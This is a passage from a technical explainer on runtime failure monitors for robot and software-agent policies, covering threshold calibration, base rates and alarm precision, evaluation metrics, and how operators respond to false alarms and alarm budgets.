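Updating an adaptive threshold requires knowing which alarms were false, but if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody can observe whether the run would have succeeded. Only runs without an alarm can be recorded as successes, so the recorded error is always 0. In the example above, each of these successes would raise α_now by half a percentage point. After 80 of them, α_now would have risen from 10% to 50%, and about half of all runs that would have succeeded would stop needlessly, although the log would still show no false alarms.

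Counting every stopped run as a false alarm raises the threshold even when the alarms are right. When a run continues after a person helps, it is still unclear whether the alarm was right, because the robot might have succeeded without help.

If failures are harmless, the operator can let some runs continue after an alarm. For example, the robot could continue in a random fifth of alarmed runs, and the update could count each false alarm found this way five times. The average adjustment would be right, but a single false alarm would lower α_now by 22.5 percentage points instead of 4.5, so γ would have to be smaller. After a move or an upgrade, the operator could also let the monitor record alarms for a while without stopping the robot.

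Researchers can instead repeat the same situation with and without the stop. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) did this with a VLA-controlled arm, using the same ten initial states for each task. Without the stop, 83 of 180 runs with a fault became unsafe, so stopping all 180 would have interrupted 97 runs that stayed safe.

People can also supply the missing labels. According to *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the ARMADA system adjusts its threshold after both missed failures and false alarms, and the ConformalDAgger system uses occasional labels from an expert.

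Some monitors get feedback before the run ends. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) predicts how safe an action is, compares the prediction with a value available at the next step, and updates α. This works because prediction errors show up almost immediately, whereas an alarm that predicts whether a towel will end up folded can't be checked until the run ends.

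### After a policy update

A policy update can change the robot's movements, its observations and the internal features that some monitors use. The designer should first check whether the score still ranks failed runs above successful ones, because changing the threshold cannot fix a bad ranking.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* tested how monitors handle a change of task, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small physical arms. Each task had its own version of the policy, so the policy changed too. A monitor trained on the first task had an AUC of 0.62 there and 0.54 after the switch, close to guessing. Refitting only the last layer of the monitor's network after every run raised the AUC to 0.66, compared with 0.61 from retraining the whole monitor, even though the retraining procedure was given the time of the switch. These monitors are still weak, partly because each started with only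 10 training runs.

If the ranking is still good, the designer needs new successful runs to reset the threshold. Passing old recordings through the updated policy would give new internal features, but the robot's movements in those recordings would still come from the old policy.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, where the threshold also affects the policy. The threshold sets a safety margin for the robot's controller, the margin changes how the robot moves, and the new movements change the scores used to compute the threshold. The method therefore collects new runs and recomputes the threshold after every policy update.

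It also replaces α with a stricter value, so that the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ for the particular calibration set collected:

ᾱ = α − √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

For α = 10% and 95% confidence, ᾱ is positive only with at least 150 new runs (n ≥ 150). For a failure alarm, the exact calculation used earlier for missed failures requires fewer runs. If the threshold is the highest peak among 29 independent successful runs, the designer can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. A team that updates its policy every week would need at least 29 new successful runs each week to keep that assurance, and a threshold that high may miss many failures.

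## Base rates: why test results overstate how far an alarm can be trusted

A threshold can meet its specified false-alarm rate and still produce alarms that are mostly false. Precision, the chance that an alarm is right, also depends on the base rate, which is how often the robot fails. Many robot tests contain a much larger share of failures than a reliable robot would have at work, so they overstate how precise its alarms would be.

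### From error rates to precision

Suppose a share b of all runs fail. The monitor raises an alarm in a share TPR of the failed runs (the detection rate), so detected failures make up b × TPR of all runs. The remaining 1 − b of runs succeed, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share FPR of those (the false-alarm rate), so false alarms make up (1 − b) × FPR of all runs. Dividing the detected failures by all alarms gives the precision:

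precision = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR)

The monitor in the earlier 200-run example had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows what it would do, on average, in 1,000 runs.

| Base rate, b | Failed runs | Detected failures | Missed failures | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
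| 2% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

The monitor is the same in every row. As the robot fails less often, there are fewer failures to detect and more successful runs that can set off a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 111 false alarms for every failure it detects.

As failures become rarer, the absence of an alarm becomes more trustworthy. When half of the runs fail, 10% of the runs without an alarm are failures. At b = 2%, only 2 of the 884 runs without an alarm are failures, or about 0.2%.

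The same calculation is shorter in odds, which compare the chance that a run fails with the chance that it succeeds:

odds of failure after an alarm = odds before × TPR/FPR

For the example monitor, TPR/FPR is 9, so an alarm always multiplies the odds of failure by 9. At b = 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49, a 9 in 58 (15.5%) chance of failure. After an alarm, failure is almost eight times as likely as before, but the run will probably still succeed.

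For alarms to be right half the time at b = 2%, TPR/FPR has to be 49. With a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate could be at most 1.8%, and the ranking rule needs at least 54 successful calibration runs to set α that low. At b = 0.1%, the false-alarm rate could be at most 0.09%, which requires at least 1,109 successful runs. Even with enough runs, the higher threshold needed to reduce false alarms this far would probably detect fewer than 90% of failures.

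### What "confidence 1 − α" means

*SAFE* states that when a score leaves its normal band, the monitor can "declare a failure with nominal confidence 1−α". The chance that the run is failing also depends on how often runs fail, so α = 10% does not by itself mean a 90% chance of failure, though it is easy to read it that way.

The theorem instead guarantees that a successful run has at least a 90% chance of raising no alarm. Calculating the chance of failure after an alarm also requires the detection rate and the base rate, which the theorem doesn't include. *SAFE* correctly states the guarantee in its next paragraph as a limit on the false-alarm rate.

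The two probabilities can differ greatly. With α = 10%, a monitor whose score doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones raises an alarm in about 10% of failed runs and about 10% of successful runs. If 2% of all runs fail, only about 2% of the runs with an alarm are failures.

The misreading is hard to notice on a test set where half of the runs fail. If the detection rate also happens to be 90%, precision is 90% too, so the alarm seems to be right with "confidence 1 − α".

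### How testers choose the runs

The physical-robot tests in *SAFE* had equal numbers of successful and failed runs, 390 of each, across 13 tasks. In one set of simulated tests, *SAFE* left out the task of picking up a Coke can because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts. The eight tasks it kept had failure rates of 12% to 60%, with an average of 37%. Similarly, Xu and colleagues left out a simulated lifting task because both of their policies succeeded every time.

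These choices make sense for measuring detection, because a hundred attempts at the Coke task would give about two failures, too few to train a classifier or estimate a detection rate. But an alarm would be least trustworthy on the omitted tasks. The example monitor's precision would be 84% if 37% of runs failed, but 15.5% at the Coke task's failure rate.

The tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues also contained many failures. Their results include a monitor that always raises an alarm, and the base rate b can be calculated from its F1 score. This monitor detects every failure, and its precision equals b. Its F1 score, which is 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate), is therefore 2b/(1 + b), so b = F1/(2 − F1).

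| Test set | F1 of an always-on alarm | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 36% |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 71% |
| π0, physical | 0.73 | 58% |
| π0-FAST, physical | 0.77 | 62% |

With π0 on the physical arm, the always-on alarm had a higher F1 than every other monitor at all 15 values of α from 2% to 90%. The highest F1 among the other monitors was 0.665, at α = 90%. When most runs fail, an always-on alarm is usually right, so a monitor loses more F1 by missing a failed run than by interrupting a good one.

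Rao and colleagues kept failures in roughly the proportions their simulated policies produced. The table uses their results for the score that measures how much the path from noise to action bends. They don't report precision, so the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Policy and benchmark | Failed runs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 3.0% | 85% | 9.7% | 21% |
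| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 5.3% | 82% | 9.7% | 32% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 22.7% | 49% | 9.7% | 60% |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 33.2% | 40% | 10.0% | 67% |

The monitor caught about half as large a share of the failures on RoboCasa as on LIBERO. Yet its alarms were two to three times as likely to be right on RoboCasa, entirely because the base rate of failure was higher there.

When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The set in the first row had 58 failed runs and 1,878 successful ones, so a false-alarm rate of 9.7% gives about 182 false alarms. Even if the monitor had caught all 58 failures, its precision would have been 58/(58 + 182), or 24%.

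### The same problem in software agents

Monitors for software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a booking system, have the same problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. The failures were silent, meaning the agent left the task unfinished but gave a fluent answer, and the system reported no crash.

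Their monitor combined three signals. It measured how far the model's internal activity was from its activity in successful runs, did the same for the text the agent wrote, and checked whether any tool had returned an error. As with the robot monitors, they set the threshold from successful runs. Of the 165 runs in this test, 144 failed, so they used the precision formula to estimate how often alarms would be correct at more realistic failure rates.

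| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision in the test (87% failed) | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 58% | 99% | 38% | 10% |

Halving the false-alarm rate lowered detection by only 5 or 6 percentage points and raised precision by more than half. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it. They suggest setting the threshold by how many alerts the team can handle, since precision in the test is a poor predictor of precision in use.

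The corrected figures are uncertain because the test had only 21 successful runs. The 98% precision comes from 91 detected failures and 2 false alarms. With 2 false alarms in 21 successful runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 1% to 30%. If 1% of runs fail, precision could therefore range from 2% to 35%. A test set made up mostly of failures inflates precision and also gives a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is needed to correct the precision.

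### What the common metrics leave out

Balanced accuracy and AUC don't change with the base rate. Both use failed and successful runs as separate groups, so doubling the number of successful runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't shift it up or down. A test set in which half the runs failed can therefore measure them fairly, if its failures resemble those the robot will have at work.

For the same reason, neither metric reflects a monitor's precision. The example monitor has a balanced accuracy of 90% in every row of the first table, while its precision falls from 90% to 0.9%. Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor detected 64% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its precision would be 93% if half the runs failed and 21% if 2% did.

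AUC is also less useful when failures are rare. At b = 2%, alarms can be right at least half the time only if the false-alarm rate is about 2% or less, so only the leftmost 2% of the ROC curve matters, and that part can contribute at most 0.02 to the AUC. Of two monitors with an AUC of 0.95, one could detect 70% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1% and the other only 10%. Their precisions would then be 59% and 17%. Reporting the detection rate at one or two low false-alarm rates would be more useful to a designer, although measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% takes several hundred successful runs.

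F1 includes precision, so it changes with the base rate, and scores from different test sets can't be compared directly. At a base rate of 58%, an alarm that always fires scores 0.73. At 2%, it scores 0.04, while the example monitor scores 0.26.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested a language model as a judge, and the results show that a bad monitor can score well on F1. The judge read the full transcript of each run and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the agent had failed. In this larger test, 596 of 660 runs were failures. The judge gave 100 to 640 runs, including all 64 successful ones, and 0 to the other 20. If a score of 100 counts as an alarm, its precision was 90%, its detection rate 97% and its F1 score 0.93, but its balanced accuracy was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. If only 5% of runs had failed, its precision would have been 4.8%, so runs that set off the alarm would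 have failed slightly less often than runs overall.

Xu and colleagues report another measure, weighted accuracy:

weighted accuracy = β·TPR + (1 − β)·TNR

Here β is the share of runs that succeed. The measure is described as showing how well a monitor matches the true mix of successes and failures, but its weights reverse that mix, because the detection rate, which concerns failed runs, is weighted by β. If 99% of runs succeed, an always-on alarm has a weighted accuracy of 0.99, and the example monitor has 0.90. In the towel-folding task, where the policy succeeded in 96% of runs, an always-on alarm would score 0.96.

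These measures give very different weights to a missed failure. Plain accuracy counts it the same as a false alarm. When 99% of runs succeed, balanced accuracy counts it as much as 99 false alarms, because it gives successful and failed runs the same total weight even though there are 99 times as many successful ones. Weighted accuracy multiplies by 99 again, so a missed failure counts as much as 9,801 false alarms, a ratio few designers would choose on purpose. Xu and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which gives an always-on alarm only 0.5.

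### Precision falls as robots improve

Many robots fail often enough for their alarms to be believable. *SAFE* cites success rates of 30–60% for VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, so 40–70% of runs fail. At those base rates, the example monitor's precision would be between 86% and 95%. A test set in which half the runs are failures is therefore a reasonable approximation of a robot attempting unfamiliar tasks.

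As the policy improves, a larger share of alarms are false. For any monitor, half of the alarms are false when the failure rate b equals FPR/(TPR + FPR), and most are false when b is lower. For the example monitor, this point is b = 10%, or 90% success, the upper end of the 80–90% range that *SAFE* cites for familiar tasks. An update that raises the robot's success rate from 50% to 98% makes it much safer by cutting missed failures from 50 to 2 per 1,000 runs. But it also nearly doubles false alarms, from 50 to 98, so people may conclude that the monitor has become worse.

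The monitor may also become worse at detecting failures. The calculation holds the detection rate constant, but a policy update may mostly remove obvious failures, such as a gripper closing beside the object, and leave subtle ones that are harder to detect. The designer can check this only by measuring the detection rate again on the new policy's failures.

A warehouse robot repeats the same kind of job so many times that even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings of a robot arm in an Amazon warehouse that takes one object at a time out of a container and places it on a tray. The paper describes defects caused by the robot, such as picking up several objects at once or damaging the packaging, as "rare, but costly". A person monitored the picks and resolved any defects.

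The recordings for defect detection include over 100,000 picks without a defect, and more than 19,000 images and 4,000 videos of picks with one. We can't work out the defect rate from these counts, because several cameras could photograph the same pick and a training collection needs many defects however rare they are. Mitash and colleagues labelled about 235,000 picks for a separate test of recognising objects. If 1% of that many picks had a defect, the example monitor would catch 2,115 of the 2,350 defects and raise about 23,000 false alarms, giving a precision of 8%.

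A robot that does several jobs has a different base rate for each. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 runs are familiar tasks with b = 2%, and 100 are new tasks with b = 50%. With the example monitor, the new tasks produce 50 alarms, of which 45 are right. The familiar tasks produce about 104 alarms, of which 16 are right. Overall precision is 40%, which is much lower than the precision on new tasks and much higher than the precision on familiar ones. An operator who knows that the robot is attempting something new has good reason to take the alarm more seriously.

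### Correcting a predicted probability

Some monitors display a probability of failure instead of a plain alarm. If the designer trained the monitor on runs that failed half the time, a displayed 90% is too high for a robot that fails in 2% of runs. The correction uses odds again. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and:

new odds = old odds × [b_new/(1 − b_new)] ÷ [b_old/(1 − b_old)]

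For p = 90%, the old odds are 9. The odds of failure in the training set were 1, and at work they are 2/98, or 1/49, so the new odds are 9/49, a probability of 15.5%. This equals the example monitor's precision at b = 2%, because in both cases the evidence multiplies the odds by 9.

| Probability shown, b = 50% | Corrected probability, b = 2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 15.5% |
| 98% | 50% |
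| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the runs, so the AUC stays the same. The alarms also stay the same if the designer converts the threshold to the new scale, where 90% becomes 15.5%. If the designer instead leaves the threshold at 90%, the alarm will go off only when the old value would have been above 99.7%, and it may miss many failures.

The old base rate in the formula is the one the monitor effectively learned from, which may differ from the share of failures in the training set. For example, the version of SAFE that outputs a number between 0 and 1 was trained with weights that made up for the unequal numbers of failed and successful runs, so it learned roughly as if half the runs had failed. In the LIBERO tests, π0 failed in about 15% of runs. If the output were otherwise a calibrated probability, a value of 90% would mean a 61% chance of failure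 on those tasks.

The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate and that only the proportion of failures has changed, so that failed and successful runs each look as they did before. A new camera position would break the second assumption.

The correction also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. A displayed 99% corrects to 67%, and a displayed 99.9% corrects to 95%. To confirm that a displayed 99.9% is accurate, the designer would have to show that only about 1 in 1,000 runs with that value succeed, which takes several thousand such runs.

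The highest probability in a run tends to be too high, even if each estimate is accurate for its own planning step, because it is the largest of many estimates. For an alarm based on this peak, it is safer to measure the detection and false-alarm rates over whole runs and put them into the precision formula.

### Estimating the base rate

Both corrections need b for the setting where the robot will work. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the robot there without letting the alarm stop it, and count the failures. The estimate should come with an interval, because a small number of failures leaves b very uncertain. The table gives exact 95% intervals for three trials in which 2% of runs failed, and the precision the example monitor would have at each end.

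| Runs | Failures | 95% interval for b | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 52% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.5% to 5.0% | 5% to 32% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1.4% to 2.7% | 12% to 20% |

A trial with 50 runs provides almost no information about precision. A trial with no failures can be more useful, because it gives an upper bound on b. If 100 runs all succeed, b is probably below 3%, and the precision of the example monitor is then below about 21%. These intervals assume that the runs are independent and typical of the robot's work. Fifty attempts with the same towel on the same afternoon would provide less information than the table suggests.

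If the alarm stops the robot during the trial, the failure rate among finished runs will be much lower than the true base rate, b. With the example monitor and a true b of 2%, only 0.2% of the finished runs would be failures. Using 0.2% as b in the formula would give a precision of 2% instead of 15.5%.

The share of runs with an alarm, a, offers another estimate that doesn't require anyone to label the outcomes. Since a = b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR:

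b = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the example monitor raises an alarm in 11.6% of runs, then b = (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 9% instead of 10%, b is 3.2%, and if it is 11%, b is 0.8%. A threshold calibrated on 50 successful runs has a false-alarm rate that typically varies by about 4 percentage points, so the method is of little use for estimating b when failures are rare. It works better as a warning, because if the share of runs with an alarm suddenly doubles, either the robot is failing more often or the monitor's error rates have changed.

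Where it is safe to let runs continue after an alarm, the designer can measure precision directly instead of calculating it from estimates of b, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If 8 of 50 runs with an alarm go on to fail, precision is 16%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 29%. At b = 2%, the example monitor would take about 430 runs to produce 50 alarms. The measured precision applies only to the current threshold, policy and mix of tasks.

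## How operators respond to false alarms and misses

When 2% of runs fail, 98 of every 116 alarms from the example monitor are false, and someone has to answer all 116. People who hear many alarms that need no action tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. This happens partly because false alarms make people believe the alarms less, which is called the cry-wolf effect, and partly because so many interruptions would tire an operator even if every alarm were right.

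The consequences of ignoring alarms depend on the operator's job. According to *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, people who look after remote robots such as sidewalk delivery robots either watch the camera feeds continuously or wait for alerts. Operators who wait for alerts are no longer supervising the robots if they stop answering alarms.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving the system alone when the alarm is silent. Too much compliance leads to needless interventions, and too much reliance leads to unnoticed failures.

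*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains that compliance and reliance should depend on different facts. When an alarm sounds, the operator needs to know what fraction of runs with an alarm go on to fail, which is the precision. When the monitor is silent, the operator needs to know what fraction of silent runs are going well. For the example monitor at a 2% failure rate, these figures are 15.5% and 99.8%, so a rational operator would doubt each alarm and ignore the robot the rest of the time. More false alarms would reduce only this operator's compliance, and more misses would reduce only their reliance.

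A rational operator would also respond to either all or none of a set of indistinguishable alarms, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. Yet when 70% of such alarms are right, people often respond to about 70% of them, a habit called probability matching that Schuler (2024) describes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. Responding to a random 70% of the alarms would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for responding to every alarm.

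### The gauge experiment

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students did two tasks at once. Each student had to use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place at the top of a screen, and press a key when the value on a gauge below it left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, with a bar for thousands, a needle for hundreds, and a permitted range that changed in every trial.

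After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 scored 30-second trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid. The other three groups heard a synthetic voice when an automated aid detected a failure, and knew in advance whether the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected by the aid | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
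| False alarms by the aid | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Tracking error | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person tells failures from normal trials, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone who favours neither answer, a d′ of 2.04 means answering correctly in about 85% of trials, and 2.61 in about 90%. The report's text seems to have swapped the first two tracking errors, so they appear here in the order that fits its conclusions.

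Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, but the students did significantly worse on the gauge with false alarms than with misses. They also did worse than the students with no aid.

As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. They accepted 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were usually checking the gauge before they answered. Misses didn't reduce compliance. Students whose aid had misses responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds and accepted all of them.

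Misses did reduce reliance on the aid. Students in that group caught 95% of the failures it missed, which they could do only by watching the gauge themselves.

Unexpectedly, false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid never missed a failure in that group, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the voice sounded. But even before any alarm or failure, their tracking was worse than with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking down at the gauge. Their tracking was also worse than in the group with misses, but not statistically significantly so, and the two groups had only eight and seven students after the researchers excluded one for unusually poor tracking. The evidence that false alarms do more harm overall therefore comes mainly from the gauge task.

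Students in the group with false alarms may also have looked down because they expected an alarm. The voice sounded in 72 of their 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student could reasonably check the gauge to prepare. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that these students responded more slowly than those in other groups, when preparation should have made them faster.

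Failures were also more common in the experiment than in robot supervision. Because half of the trials contained a failure, 40 of the 72 alarms were right, a precision of 56%. If only 2% of trials had contained a failure, the same aid would have had a precision of 2.5%.

The students were also not experienced operators. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and step in once per tunnel when they thought it needed help. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that professionals would react as students do.

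### Evidence for and against

An earlier experiment used eye tracking to measure attention. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures. When busy inspecting a target, pilots with an aid prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4 seconds for pilots with an aid prone to misses. Pilots detected 42% of failures with the aid prone to false alarms, 58% with the aid prone to misses and 92% with no aid. When they were less busy, every group detected every failure.

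The eye tracking also supports the finding about reliance. During quiet periods, pilots with a perfect aid spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges. The figure was 11.3% when the aid gave false alarms and 18.6% when it had misses. Pilots with no aid spent 13%, so an aid with false alarms barely reduced the time spent watching the gauges.

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and her co-authors tried to remove this difference in a test where 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Students saw a red or green cue before each image and learned after each answer whether they were right. Although 90% of green cues were right in both groups, students relied on them when 95% of red cues were right but ignored them when only 75% were. Raising the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance with red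 cues. So false alarms can reduce trust in the absence of an alarm even when misses are just as visible.

Other results favor a lower alert threshold, even though it produces more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, tested student pilots who did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots used an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve used one with a lower threshold and four times as many false alarms as misses. The lower threshold slowed some responses, but the pilots' sensitivity was much higher (3.38 compared with 1.89) and their tracking was better. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the gain.

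About 70% of the alerts with the lower threshold were correct, and about half of the aircraft were on a collision course. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to rare events, where precision may be far below 50%. Their experiment shows that lowering a threshold can help operators when most alarms are still correct, but it gives little support for a robot alarm that is correct one time in six.

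Misses can also have the stronger effect on trust. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler summarises, people running a simulated chemical plant became about 25% less willing to accept an alarm without checking it when the precision of alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their willingness to accept silence dropped by a similar amount when the share of silences that were correct fell by only 5 percentage points, from 98% to 93%.

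Schuler also combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. People followed alarms without checking more often when the alarms were more precise, and they trusted silence without checking more often when silence was more accurate. The slopes of these two relationships did not differ significantly. The analysis doesn't settle whether false alarms also make people rely less on silence, because it didn't compare alarm precision with people's responses to silence.

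### When an aid stops helping

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon fitted a line through 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid has to be to improve on a person working alone. Schuler reports that the line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of about 70%. Bartlett and McCarley's later *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found that aids with reliabilities of 85% and 96% improved people's detection, which fits the estimate.

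Reliability here means accuracy, so a monitor can have high reliability but low precision. The example monitor is 90% reliable, well above the 70% estimate, even when most of its alarms are false. That estimate comes from experiments in which failures were common, so it isn't a suitable pass mark for a robot that rarely fails.

Operators' performance with an alarm should still be compared with their performance without one. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them on others. They suggest several ways the software could increase errors even if readers aren't lazy and don't trust it blindly. Checking false prompts may leave less time to search the rest of the image. A reader may also wait to see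 whether the software marks a borderline feature, and let it pass when it doesn't. Similarly, an operator who would have stopped a wobbling robot might wait for an alarm and let the robot continue when none sounds.

### Hospitals, control rooms and machine guards

The best-known evidence of alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, about 89% were false.

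Those counts don't measure how staff reacted to the alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses caring for real patients for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm the more nonactionable alarms (those needing no action) they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. Busy periods could produce both more alarms and slower responses, so the study doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delay.

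The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, limit the number of alarms per operator. The widely used standard ISA-18.2 and guide EEMUA 191 both treat a long-run average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable, and ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two. These are rules of thumb for control rooms, where an alarm may require some diagnosis, so a robot operator who only needs to glance at a camera image may be able to handle more.

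Workers can also bypass a safeguard that gets in their way. A 2006 survey by the HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. Needless stops from a failure alarm create a similar temptation for operators who can mute the alarm or raise its threshold. If they do, the detection rate measured in testing no longer applies.

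### One person and several robots

A person who supervises one robot can watch it between alarms, but a person who supervises several relies increasingly on alarms to decide where to look. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. They kept track of the whole fleet when it had 5 to 10 drones, but with more, they shifted towards reacting to problems as they came up.

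In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robot arms while the robots' policies are still being trained. One walks the floor, watches the robots and resets objects. The other stays at a remote control station and takes over when the floor operator or a predictive model sends a request. This way, the trained remote operator doesn't have to watch twelve robots as well as control them.

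Average workload can make larger fleets look easy to manage. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent helping one robot with four tasks and multiplied by ten. On average, ten robots would occupy the person 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper notes that this estimate doesn't account for several robots needing help at once, and suggests pausing only the robots that are waiting while the others continue.

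Alarms wait much longer as an operator gets busier. Suppose 50 robots each do 60 runs an hour, nearly all of them successful, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. That gives 3,000 runs and about 30 false alarms an hour. If alarms come at random and each takes a minute to deal with, the operator is busy half the time and an alarm waits 30 seconds on average. If 1% of the runs fail and the monitor detects 90% of those failures, the 27 true alarms bring the total to about 57 an hour, and the average wait rises to almost nine minutes.

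Whether a robot can wait for an operator depends on what it does in the meantime. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tested ways of guiding automated vehicles past road works, found that alert, rested operators could handle several requests at once within limits. It suggests that the limit depends more on how long a vehicle can be left alone. A robot arm that can safely hold still can wait its turn, but one that is about to drop a tray needs an automatic response.

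### An alarm budget

An operator's limited attention can determine the threshold. Let R be the number of runs per hour across the fleet and A the number of alarms the operator can handle per hour. The monitor may then raise an alarm in at most a share A/R of runs. True alarms use part of this budget, so the highest false-alarm rate it allows is:

FPR ≤ (A/R − b·TPR) / (1 − b)

The table assumes a budget of six alarms an hour, which is the control-room average, and robots that each do 60 runs an hour. The last column gives the failure rate at which true alarms alone would use the whole budget if the monitor detects 90% of failures.

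| Robots per operator | Runs per hour | Share of runs that may raise an alarm | Failure rate that uses the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 300 | 2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 600 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0.2% | 0.22% |

At a failure rate of 2%, 50 such robots would set off 54 true alarms an hour, so one operator could not supervise them within this budget even with no false alarms. The owner would need more operators, a better policy or robots that recover without help. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there would be 2.7 true alarms an hour, leaving room for 3.3 false ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, which the ranking rule can guarantee only with at least 908 successful calibration runs.

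If the only aim is to stay within the budget, the designer can set the threshold without labelled runs. The designer can rank the peak scores of 3,000 recent runs, successful and failed together, and use the seventh highest as the threshold, so that six of those runs would have raised an alarm.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea to robot learning. A person takes over when the robot needs help, and the robot's policy learns from the corrections. The person chooses what share of the time the robot should ask for help. The robot asks when a situation looks too unfamiliar or when the estimated chance of success is too low. Both thresholds come from ranking the scores of situations the robot has already met, so with a target of 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of those scores would trigger a request. Since either score can trigger a request, the total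 could be nearly 2%. The target also applies to moments within a run, not to whole runs.

Ten people tested the method by looking after three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and the people's was 58% higher.

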